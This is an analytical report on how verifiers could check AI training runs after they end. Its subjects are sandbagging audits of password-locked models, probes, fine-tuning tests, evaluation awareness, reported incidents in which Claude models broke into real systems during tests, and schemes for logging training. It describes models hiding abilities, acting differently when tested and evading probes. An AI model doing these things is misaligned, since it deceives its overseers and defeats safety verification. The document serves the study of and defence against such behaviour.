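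| Model | What it was | Auditors' suspicion without fine-tuning | Auditors' suspicion with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

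The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The percentages they gave probably overstate their confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme figures.

Cedar fooled them because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Its makers had trained Cedar, which has 70 billion weights, to imitate a real model with 8 billion. One question listed some furniture and musical instruments and asked for the number of instruments. Cedar correctly answered 11 when given the password. Without it, Cedar worked through the list, correctly left out the chairs, and answered 8, with no sign that the error was deliberate.

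The auditors also suspected honest models such as Yew, a padded copy of a model they had for comparison and knew to be honest. They found Yew's behaviour suspicious partly because they expected a model of its size to perform better. They also tried 16 system prompts (standing instructions to the model), including Bible verses. They thought a large jump in score would expose a model that was deliberately underperforming, but honest models often improved just as much.

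### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning exposed Cedar. For each test, the auditors picked one task that Cedar had struggled with and trained it repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. They then kept the version that improved most on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose to at least the level it reached with the password. This method takes far less compute than the original training, but the verifier needs a copy of the weights that it can modify.

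The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, a single solution raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. They judged that further fine-tuning would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. That would have made four of the five verdicts correct, with Baobab still wrongly suspected. A verifier working after training could take those extra days, but it wouldn't have hindsight.

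The demonstration used for fine-tuning has to match the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on other kinds of task brought out much of Cedar's hidden ability, because Cedar underperformed broadly, but did not work on Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests did not help with either. A verifier therefore has to guess which ability a developer might have hidden and obtain at least one correct demonstration of it. For a weapons-related ability, experts would have to write out something dangerous, and the verifier would have to keep it secret from the developer whose model is being tested.

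Fine-tuning can also make an honest model look dishonest. It raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points, and the comparison model's score on a reasoning test by the same amount. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. The fine-tuning taught them something new in that case. Even with Oak, the gain was much larger than the 13 points its password unlocked.

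This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove deception, but an agreement could partly avoid it by limiting the model's score after an agreed amount of fine-tuning. The verifier then wouldn't have to decide whether the model was holding back. The limit would have to be high enough to allow for the gains that fine-tuning produces in models that weren't holding back. Testing after fine-tuning would also account for what someone who obtained the weights could do, since they would likely fine-tune them.

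Harack and colleagues feared that fine-tuning would fail to recover an ability hidden by a well-made password lock, because the locked model might show no trace of it. Results from Cedar and Oak suggest that this is less of an obstacle. However, both came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own reasoning. Developers may also learn to make models that resist fine-tuning, which Harack and colleagues point out would rule out this kind of test. An agreement might have to treat such resistance as a reason to reject a model.

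### Looking inside the model

A verifier with the weights can also study the model's activations while it answers. Taylor and colleagues' auditors used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds the results into a score. To choose those numbers, they told each model to play an honest or dishonest character, gave it true or false statements, and looked for the combination of activations that best separated the two cases. They then applied the probe during the real tests.

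The probe worked on Cedar, giving it clearly higher deception scores than the comparison model across many tests. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. Yet the auditors largely ignored this evidence because they couldn't tell whether the probe was detecting deception. They had some reason for doubt, since double negatives also set the probe off, as Baobab's makers had intended, and the probe for Oak failed the auditors' own checks. Taylor and colleagues later compared Maple's scores with those from a wider range of ordinary conversations and found that better calibration would have prevented a false alarm about Maple.

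Two other methods tried after the game gave mixed results. One disturbed the activations with random noise to see whether hidden ability came out. The other used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Neither gave strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using it.

The game's rules did not let the makers train their models to defeat such probes, but a developer determined to cheat could do so, and earlier research has shown that such training is possible. Checking after training helps the verifier here if the developer has already committed to the final weights, because the verifier can use a probe the developer has never seen and the developer cannot retrain the model in response.

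### Using the training record

The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game saw only finished models. An honest training transcript would have made Cedar easier to audit, because it would have shown a large model learning to imitate a much smaller one whenever a certain string was missing. Harack and colleagues suggest searching the data automatically and inspecting the training code for signs of a password. They are unsure how well this would work, since a developer might be able to hide a password lock in data that looks harmless.

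The verifier can also compare checkpoints. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous biology rises from 30% to 45% over most of the run and then falls to 12%, while its scores in chemistry and programming keep improving. The developer may have locked the ability or trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning the last checkpoint would help to distinguish the two, and the verifier can compare the resulting score with the earlier 45%. The verifier would see no such drop if the developer had installed the lock from the start.

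Developers already examine intermediate versions of their models for their own purposes. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic checked for deliberate underperformance by sampling 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from a mixture that included two partly trained versions of the model and the final one. Another model then searched them for signs of sandbagging or refusal. Mowshowitz objects that this relies on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would underperform deliberately and never mention it. Cedar's makers trained the behaviour in directly, so they did not need the model to reason about it in writing.

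With spare compute, the verifier can test the developer's code and data separately. Harack and colleagues propose training small models with the developer's secret code on known data, to measure how quickly performance improves with scale. If three small models score 40%, 50% and 60%, each with ten times the compute of the one before, the verifier might expect about 70% from the next tenfold increase. If the full-sized model used that much compute but scored only 45%, it would look suspicious. Such extrapolations are often wrong, so the gap would justify a closer look but not an accusation. The verifier can also train a well-known public algorithm on a random part of the declared data to check that the data are what the developer described.

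Some checks will sometimes need human judgment. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre where human assessors could see the parts of the material that the developer had agreed to show, then send out a single bit for each judgment, compliant or not. Because assessors' memories can't be wiped like a computer's, they might have to accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for some years, or in extreme cases live at an isolated site. Harack and colleagues doubt that assessors would add much when checking a dataset of many terabytes, but assessors could help to resolve an alarm raised by an automatic test.

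The developer will want to check the tests too, because a verifier could misuse a secret one. It could, for example, find out whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn of a weakness in the other side's defences. Harack and colleagues would therefore let the developer refuse a test. If it refuses one that looks reasonable, other states may conclude that it is hiding something.

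### Searching old records again

A saved record can be tested more than once. In 2026 Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The first search missed a case, so Anthropic later had to search again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the searches.

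Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the independent evaluator METR, staff came across a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

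The fourth incident was found seven months after it happened, and only because Anthropic had kept records that nobody had thought to search. The second search was much wider than any person could have managed, but it could not catch an incident that showed none of the signs used in the first. If the transcripts are kept, a later search could still find such incidents.

Later tests make cheating riskier for a developer, because a false record made in 2026 has to pass both the tests of 2026, which the developer may know well, and those of 2030, which nobody has written yet. Suppose each year's new tools have a 20% chance of exposing a trick, independently of earlier years. The chance of discovery is then 67% after five years and 89% after ten. The true chances may be much lower, since a trick that defeats one tool may defeat its successors for the same reason. A state that expects a decisive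 advantage within two years may also not care about being caught in ten.

Harack and colleagues suggest that agreements should require anything a developer submits to also undergo tests invented later. A cheating developer would then expect either to be caught or to have to refuse a reasonable test in front of other states. Commitments make this threat credible because the developer cannot secretly replace the old record with a better one. However, each test the developer sees becomes less useful against its next model, so the verifier needs a steady supply of new tests.

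### Why a clean result proves little

Harack and colleagues write that testing a model's capabilities gives a lower bound on what it can do. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it with a better prompt, better tools or a password. People keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release.

With more compute, a verifier can run more tests and set a tighter limit on a model's success rate, but only under the conditions tested. If a model fails all of 300 attempts at a task, the verifier can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. With 10,000 failures, that limit falls to 0.03%. But the model may have been trained to show the ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the password is four words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and the verifier learns nothing from 10,000 attempts without the password about what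 the model does with it.

Testing one model at a time may also miss what it can do as part of a larger system. Harack and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds an enormous system from smaller models, each of which may pass testing on its own. The researchers don't know which combination of tests would catch this.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In a simple case, Oak's "password" was the indentation of the instructions describing its software tools. Oak underperformed when they had the usual four-space indentation and worked normally when they had two. A verifier with time to run every task in several formats might have found this by accident, but one with a single standard test would not have.

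Newer models often recognise tests without any such trigger. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how far the model treated a situation as a test. The judge connected this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

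These figures don't measure how much the models' behaviour changed. cheema (2026) makes this criticism in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, having found little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A model that notices a test is a problem for the verifier only if it then behaves differently. If it acts more cautiously, a rule about behaviour becomes hard to check, and running the same test many more times won't help.

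### An outside review and its doubts

Since no test can prove that a danger is absent, an assessor has to argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues this way about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledges that it could be wrong if the models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

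That October, METR staff examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

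A verdict that rests on a model's limited capabilities has to be renewed with every stronger model, and the tests used to measure those capabilities are becoming less informative. In another part of the report, on AI that automates AI research, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has raised the more general problem that companies and outside evaluators both rely on judgments about how reliable their own assessments are. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in such a judgment.

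The October reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own for the review, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data from Anthropic. This review covered the section on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. The two reviews covered different risks, so greater access may not explain why only the second disputed whether a threshold had been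 crossed.

Anthropic could still remove non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing information. An international verifier would need at least that much freedom, because otherwise other states could not tell whether a state had removed evidence against itself from the report.

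## What is lost when training ends

Evidence about a training run can be missing because the developer withheld it or because nobody saved it. Harack and colleagues treat unsaved data as a small gap, limited to short-lived structures such as gradient updates. The size of the gap depends on what else goes unsaved and how much of the missing data the verifier can work out from the surviving records.

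### What a run discards

Besides activations, gradients and unsaved weights, a run loses most of the optimizer's state. Common optimizers keep two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (momentum) and one of their squares (variance). Each step overwrites both, so only the versions saved in checkpoints survive. The chips also constantly send each other activations, gradients and pieces of the weights, and this traffic normally leaves no record.

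Reinforcement learning also produces the model's attempts at its tasks, usually called "rollouts", and the grader's scores for them. Developers typically discard the rollouts after each update, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026). If the model uses outside tools, a rollout also depends on what a search engine, web page or database returned at that moment, and the same request may get a different reply a week later.

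### Recomputable, storable or unrecoverable

A verifier can recompute a value if everything that determined it survives. For example, if the verifier wants the gradient from step 1,500 and the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 1,000, it can load that checkpoint, train for 499 steps on the recorded data, and then compute the gradient for the next batch. This also works within a single step. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a layer's input activations and weights determine its output activations. An auditor can therefore recompute most layers' activations from a few saved ones.

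A value is storable if the developer could have saved it at the time, even if doing so would have used disk space, slowed training or reduced secrecy. Saving matters most for values that nothing else determines, such as a web page's reply. A value is unrecoverable if no copy survives and the remaining records don't determine it. A storable value becomes unrecoverable when the developer deletes the last copy, unless the value is recomputable.

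| What the run produces | Can the verifier recompute it? | Could the developer store it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and activations | Yes, from a checkpoint, the data and the settings | Yes, but they take up a great deal of space |
| Weights and optimizer state between checkpoints | Yes, in the same way | Yes, by saving more checkpoints |
| Traffic between chips | Only the traffic that the declared training would have caused | In practice, only a sample |
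| The model's attempts | Only if text generation repeats exactly and all outside replies survive | Yes, cheaply if they are text |
| Scores | Yes, if the attempts and an automatic grader survive; no, if people gave the scores | Yes, very cheaply |
| Replies from tools and websites | Only if someone can restore the tool or site to its earlier state | Yes |
| The rest of an outside website's state | No | Only if the developer runs the site |
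| Copying or secret use of the weights | No | Only in separate records of access and network traffic |

Recomputing part of a training run accurately requires a complete checkpoint. Some checkpoints hold only the weights to save space, and omit the optimizer's running averages, such as momentum. Suppose the new momentum is 0.9 times the old momentum plus 0.1 times the gradient, and the weight moves by 0.01 times the new momentum. If the old momentum was 0.3 and the gradient is 0.1, the new momentum is 0.28 and the weight moves by 0.0028. A verifier who doesn't know the old momentum and starts from zero computes a move of only 0.0001. To replay this part of the run correctly, the verifier has to start from an earlier checkpoint that includes the optimizer's state.

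Recomputing also gives only the values that the *declared* training would have produced. If a replay doesn't lead to the next checkpoint, the verifier learns that the record is wrong but can't recover the real gradients. The two checkpoints show only the net change in each weight, which many sequences of updates could produce. A weight that rose by 0.012 over three steps may have risen by 0.004 each time, or risen by 0.020 and then fallen by 0.008. So the verifier may be able to show that a developer made a false declaration, but not which rule the run broke.

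### What it would cost to keep everything

Suppose a model with a trillion weights trains for 100,000 steps over 100 days. A complete checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per weight, four each for the weight, its momentum and its variance. Each checkpoint is therefore 12 terabytes (TB), and 100 of them take up 1.2 petabytes (PB). Gradients at 2 bytes per weight take up 2 TB per step, or 200 PB for the whole run, which is 167 times as much as the checkpoints.

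Activations take up far more space, because there is a separate set for every token. If the model has 100 layers and each one outputs 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, each token produces 2 megabytes. A run on 10 trillion tokens then produces 20,000 PB, not counting the intermediate values inside each layer.

Baker and colleagues estimated storage costs using a consumer drive that held 2 TB and cost $90. At that price, the drives alone would cost:

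| What the developer keeps | Size | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 complete checkpoints | 1.2 PB | $54,000 |
| Gradients from every step | 200 PB | $9 million |
| A complete checkpoint at every step | 1,200 PB | $54 million |
| The activations leaving each layer | 20,000 PB | $900 million |

A large developer could probably afford the $9 million to keep the gradients. It would have to write 2 TB every 86 seconds, or about 23 gigabytes per second, which is demanding but plausible for a cluster with thousands of machines. However, the developer would gain little, because a verifier who can replay the run can recompute any gradient it needs. Stored gradients would be more useful after a failed replay, but a developer who falsified the data could falsify the gradients too, unless a device outside its control had recorded them.

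Traffic between chips is harder to store. Baker and colleagues calculate that a device recording all traffic through one connection would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Even at the slowest rate, one device would collect 864 PB in 100 days, over four times as much as all the gradients. They conclude that such devices would have to record random samples or process the data as it passes through. Harack and colleagues also consider it impractical to log all traffic between closely connected chips, and suggest logging what enters and leaves larger groups of machines.

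The verifier can recompute most of this traffic, but the recomputed version would not include anything the developer sent beyond its declared training. To find out whether the chips were also doing something else, the verifier needs a record of what they actually sent.

### What exact repetition would change

An approximate replay gives approximate gradients, which are usually good enough for checking a stretch of pretraining, but the replay is much less useful for recovering a missing text. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and then drawing one at random. Suppose the options are "add" and "multiply", and the model outputs "add" if a random number is below the probability of "add". The saved seed gives the random number 0.61237. In the original run, the probability of "add" was 0.61238, so the model output "add". In the replay, rounding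 changes that probability to 0.61236, so the model outputs "multiply". The two attempts may then solve the problem in completely different ways, get different scores and change the weights differently.

The seed is enough to recover the text if the computation repeats exactly and the model doesn't depend on anything outside the developer's computers. With the software presented in *Detent* (2026), models with up to 70 billion weights write exactly the same attempt from the same seed, even when the computer is processing different requests alongside it. Generating each token took 3% longer than with the standard software. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek already has exactly repeatable routines for pretraining, later training and running the finished model, with minimal loss of speed.

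Exact repetition would also let developers save fewer checkpoints, because errors would no longer build up during a replay. In the example above, the developer could keep ten complete checkpoints instead of 100, plus a short hash of the weights after every step. Storage would fall from 1.2 PB to about 120 TB. But a verifier checking a single step might have to replay up to 10,000 steps to reach it, instead of 1,000.

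Rare hardware faults would remain. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. One found up to one error per billion device-hours, and the other found up to thirty. At the higher rate, 100,000 chips running for 100 days would have about seven errors. An honest stretch of training with an uncorrected error would fail every exact replay, because the verifier could not recreate the fault. The verifier would therefore have to treat a few isolated mismatches as possible accidents.

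### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are part of the training data, so a verifier needs them to replay the run. If the developer has deleted the attempts from step 200, a verifier who starts at step 150 has to regenerate them exactly or stop at step 200.

Saving the attempts and their scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Sheng and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics problems and saved everything it wrote, then repeated the updates on the saved attempts from the same starting weights. The replayed model's score on a separate mathematics test rose at first but fell almost to zero by step 100. With a standard correction for differences between the two models, the replayed model's score stayed close to the original's until about step 600, then dropped sharply.

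Their explanation starts with how the updates use scores. Correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and the algorithm subtracts the model's average score on the problem from each. If 60% of attempts are correct, a correct attempt counts as 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a wrong one as 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected update if the model being trained wrote the attempts. But once a replayed model has drifted even slightly from the model that wrote them, the subtraction pushes it further away, so the gap grows with each step. Sheng and colleagues note that exactly repeatable updates would reproduce the original run. If the updates can't be repeated exactly, frequent checkpoints should help, since each one lets the verifier start again before the gap gets large.

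Recreating the environment in which the model acted is also difficult. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, says that tokens alone are not enough to repeat an action. The model's developers also have to restore the files, services, tools and login sessions that the action used. They reject the replay if the restored environment no longer matches its recorded fingerprint, if software is missing, or if repeating the action gives a different result. For example, a replay could not book the last seat on a real flight if the original attempt had already booked it.

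Whether a verifier can restore a model's training environment depends largely on who controls it. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates a computer, the developers start every attempt from a saved state in an isolated environment, and a program scores the state the computer ends in. A verifier who has the starting state, the model's actions and the grading program could rerun the attempt and recompute the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that operates a live browser. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and a structured description of the page, then chooses one action. If the browser is connected to the open web, the developer can save what the model saw, but not the rest of the site or how it would have responded to other clicks. The guide also warns that an older version of one software library can break the training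 without a clear error message, so the record has to include software versions.

Some developers already keep much of this material. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes how to produce examples for training models to use tools. Each accepted example comes with the task, snapshots of the environment, a trace of the replay and the results of the checks. The developers keep these records to make sure their training data are sound, but a verifier could use them too.

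The attempts don't take up much space. A hundred million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, come to 40 TB, less than four complete checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. Adding 100 one-megabyte screenshots to each attempt raises the total to 10 PB. Drives to hold that much would cost about $450,000 at the price used above.

The need to keep saved attempts secret may be a greater burden. Sheng and colleagues also trained the original starting model to imitate saved attempts, without using any scores. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, repeated training on attempts from only the last of 1,000 steps brought the starting model within one percentage point of the final model's performance on each of three tests. A smaller model needed attempts from the last 50 steps to get that close. Anyone who obtains the starting model and the last few batches of attempts may therefore reproduce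 most of the gains from reinforcement learning. A developer has reason to guard such an archive almost as closely as the weights, and to open it only on a trusted cluster.

### Models that keep learning

A company may also update a model regularly while people are using it, which Harack and colleagues call online learning. Such training has no natural end after which a check could begin. Hourly updates would produce 8,760 versions a year, and each might be in use for only an hour. Complete checkpoints of all of them would take up 105 PB for a trillion-weight model. If the updates changed only 25 million weights, as in the fine-tuning job used to test OVIG, storing a year of hourly versions would take less than 3 TB.

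The training data may be harder to keep than the weights. If a model learns from its users' conversations, the training transcript includes those conversations, which may contain medical details or state secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs only around 0.01% as much as processing them with a large model, but they worry about confidentiality. Some leading AI companies let customers opt out of data retention, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days as one way to limit leaks. But if a company deletes conversations after a week, a verifier who arrives a month later can't replay the updates based on them. Customers could keep their own copies and hand them over on request, which seems more practical for large organisations than for millions of individuals.

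Small updates to a model require little computing power, so a company or its customers could make them on hardware that nobody monitors. Replaying every declared update to one copy of the model would not reveal changes to another copy. Harack and colleagues conclude that a rule against certain changes to a model probably requires control over every copy of it, unless developers learn to make models that resist fine-tuning.

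### Which rules the verifier can still check

Harack and colleagues are right that little is lost by checking pretraining after it ends. If the developer kept an honest transcript with complete checkpoints, the verifier can recompute the gradients and activations. The originals aren't needed to check a limit on the model's size, a ban on certain kinds of pretraining data, or a limit on pretraining compute. These checks rely on the transcript and on replay, so they have replay's usual weaknesses. A capability limit on the final model can also still be checked, because testing it requires only the finished weights.

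A complete transcript of a reinforcement learning run would contain every attempt the model made, but if developers typically discard attempts, real transcripts will often be incomplete. Memorisation tests can't fully make up for the missing attempts, because signs that a model learned from the declared data do not rule out that it also learned from undeclared data (Liu and Sharma, 2026, *Training Witnesses*).

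Even a compute limit becomes harder to check after training ends. For each task, Qwen-CUA's developers generate 20 attempts, remove any that failed for technical reasons, and train on the first 16 valid ones. Before the run, they also have the model try each candidate task eight times, and drop the tasks it always or never solves. If a developer saved only the attempts it trained on, a verifier would count 16 for every 20 generated during the run, and none of the earlier trials. To find the rest, the verifier would need separate records of how long the chips were working.

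Checking a rule about what the grader may see depends entirely on such records. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic itself disclosed. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the grader, which assigns rewards, could see the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. The error also affected two earlier models, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time.

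A verifier enforcing a ban on this kind of training could check random examples of exactly what the reward process received. Redwood Research thinks 100 examples would probably have revealed the error, and they would have had a 99.98% chance of including at least one from the affected 8%. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 examples would have only a 1% chance of including an affected episode, and the verifier would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

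All of this works only if the developer saved the inputs to the reward process. If it saved the attempts and the reward code instead, the verifier could use another test that Redwood Research suggests, changing only the written reasoning to see whether the score changes. If the developer kept only the final answers and the scores, neither test is possible. Examining the finished model may not help either. Sheng and colleagues' imitation method reached nearly the same performance without any scores, so a model's abilities don't reveal which scores its developer used.

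An agreement may also limit what a model can do at any point during training. Saved checkpoints are easy to test, and in pretraining the verifier can recreate the versions between them. But in reinforcement learning, a stronger model could appear and disappear between two checkpoints. In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues trained the starting model to imitate the saved attempts in reverse order, so that it learned from the best ones first. Its score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% over the next 900, so testing only the first and last versions would have missed the stronger model.

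If the attempts survive, the verifier may be able to rebuild an approximation of the missing versions. When Sheng and colleagues trained the starting model to imitate the attempts in their original order, its performance stayed close to the original model's throughout the run, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four tests. They needed neither scores nor intermediate checkpoints. But the rebuilt model might still differ from the original on tasks unlike those in the attempts, and a developer could delete the attempts that would reveal a forbidden ability.

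Even a perfect replay would not show whether anyone copied the stronger model before it vanished, because copying leaves the weights and the rest of the training unchanged. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model is 2 TB, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in 27 minutes. Harack and colleagues' claim is too narrow here, because a record of who copied or used the weights was never part of the training process. Their report deals with copying and use separately, through control of the places where weights are kept and monitoring of everything that leaves the data centre. If there was no such monitoring at the time, the verifier has to rely on other sources, such as the interviews and whistleblower programmes that Scher and Thiergart consider likely to be effective for checking claims about how developers work. Those depend on someone knowing about the copy and being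 willing to talk.

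## Recording evidence during training for a later check

A verifier who arrives after training can do much more if someone recorded the right evidence during the run. Even a small record, such as a hash, can tie a transcript to what the chips actually did if it is taken at a moment the developer could not predict or by equipment the developer does not control. The more demanding work of interpreting the transcript can wait. Four proposals differ mainly in what they record: the weights in a chip's memory, each update to the weights, the traffic on the network, or the intermediate results of the computation.

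### Snapshots taken by the chips

The idea goes back to Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that the firmware of AI chips (their built-in control software) should occasionally take a snapshot of the weights. To take one, the firmware pauses the chip, copies its shard of the weights to the developer's storage and computes a hash of the copy. The hash stays in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server the verifier trusts. The snapshots have to come at random times, because a developer who knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

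Later, an inspector reads the hash off the chip. The developer must then produce the matching shard and a training transcript that leads to it, which the verifier tests by replaying it on a trusted cluster. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different run would practically never produce the same shard. From replay alone, the verifier learns that a transcript could have produced some model, and the snapshot adds evidence that this chip was doing that training.

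A developer might try to invent a different model around a genuine shard. Shavit thinks this would be about as hard as faking a whole transcript, because the invented layers would have to pass the right values to the genuine ones throughout training. He offers this as an intuition, without proof.

In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, so a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take 1,000 snapshots a day. If each snapshot held up the whole cluster for a second, the run would lose about 1.2% of its time. With 100,000 chips it would lose 12%, unless each chip took snapshots less often. The verifier needs to inspect only a sample of the chips, and how many depends on the size of the run it wants to catch. But the developer has to keep transcripts even of small runs, since the verifier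 can't tell from a single shard how large a run it came from.

The firmware is the weak point, because the developer has the chips and plenty of time to attack them. Shavit proposes physical inspection, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it comes in tamper-evident packaging. Inspection helps less if the chipmaker has colluded with the developer and designed the firmware so that logging can be switched off.

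The scheme also misses chips that don't take snapshots. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Other chips do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish this from training. He therefore proposed exempting some chips at first and pressing developers to enrol more over time. Until then, the guarantee covers only the chips that the developer has agreed to enrol, and the scheme itself has not been built.

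### A record of every update

Snapshots cover a few moments of a run. Liu and Sharma record every update instead, but keep very little about each one. They call the result a witness, and they designed it so that scientists could prove what they had trained on without readers having to repeat the training. For each update, a recording program on the trainer's machines does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, and hashes the batch of data.
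2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with secret values. The result works like a roll of a die and decides whether to check this update. In the tests, it selected 1% of them.
4. If it selects the update, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one and moves on to a new signing key, so that someone who steals the key later can't rewrite earlier entries.

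The replays thus take place during the run, on the developer's own chips. The verifier then only has to read the record, which one ordinary processor core can do. The verifier checks that each update begins where the previous one ended, that the program replayed the updates that the die rolls selected, and that the final model's fingerprint appears in the record. The last check needs the model's weights, so rival states would still have to do it on a trusted cluster.

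Saving all the weights at every update would take far too much space, so the program instead multiplies them by fixed sets of numbers and hashes the results. Suppose a row of three weights is (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) and the fixed numbers are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The result is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. If the developer secretly raises the first weight to 0.6, the result becomes 1.1. To bring it back to 0.9, the developer has to change another weight, for instance by lowering the second to 0.3. With each additional set, the developer has to change at least one more weight, so with ten sets a hidden change must alter at least 11 weights in the row.

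Liu and Sharma's formal guarantee is weak against a change that preserves the fingerprint. The program has a 1% chance of selecting the update, and if it does, it directly compares one randomly chosen weight. A hidden change to 1,000 weights out of 2 billion would therefore have about a 1 in 200 million chance of discovery. The experiments are more reassuring. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's answers to chosen texts while preserving its fingerprint and ordinary behaviour, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. In another test, the changes that escaped detection barely affected the model's output. A state would presumably try harder than they did, but it would face the same difficulty of making a change that is both undetectable and useful.

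When cheating alters the fingerprint or the optimizer's state, checking a random 1% of updates has a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheats in 299 updates and a 1% chance of catching one who cheats in a single update. In tests with tampering spread evenly over the run, this rate of checking caught nearly every case large enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research. These cases included undeclared additions to the data, which the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues often miss. Checking 1% of updates would not reliably catch a small set of banned documents packed into one batch.

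The witness is useful long after training because it also contains a hash of every stretch of text of a certain length. If the verifier obtains a banned document three years later, it can hash the document in the same way and look for matches. If the rest of the record is sound, finding no match is evidence that the developer didn't use that text. Memorisation tests can't provide such evidence. But the search finds only exact wording, so a developer could evade it by changing a word in every stretch. Anyone else who holds the record could also search it to test guesses about the developer's data, so a developer with trade secrets would probably want searches to take place only on a trusted cluster.

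Data could also enter through the code, since a long enough program can contain a whole dataset. The recording program therefore saves and measures the compiled code for the update, and replays use that same code.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, which was split across two GPUs, recording and replay increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Nobody has yet shown how large the overhead would be on thousands of chips.

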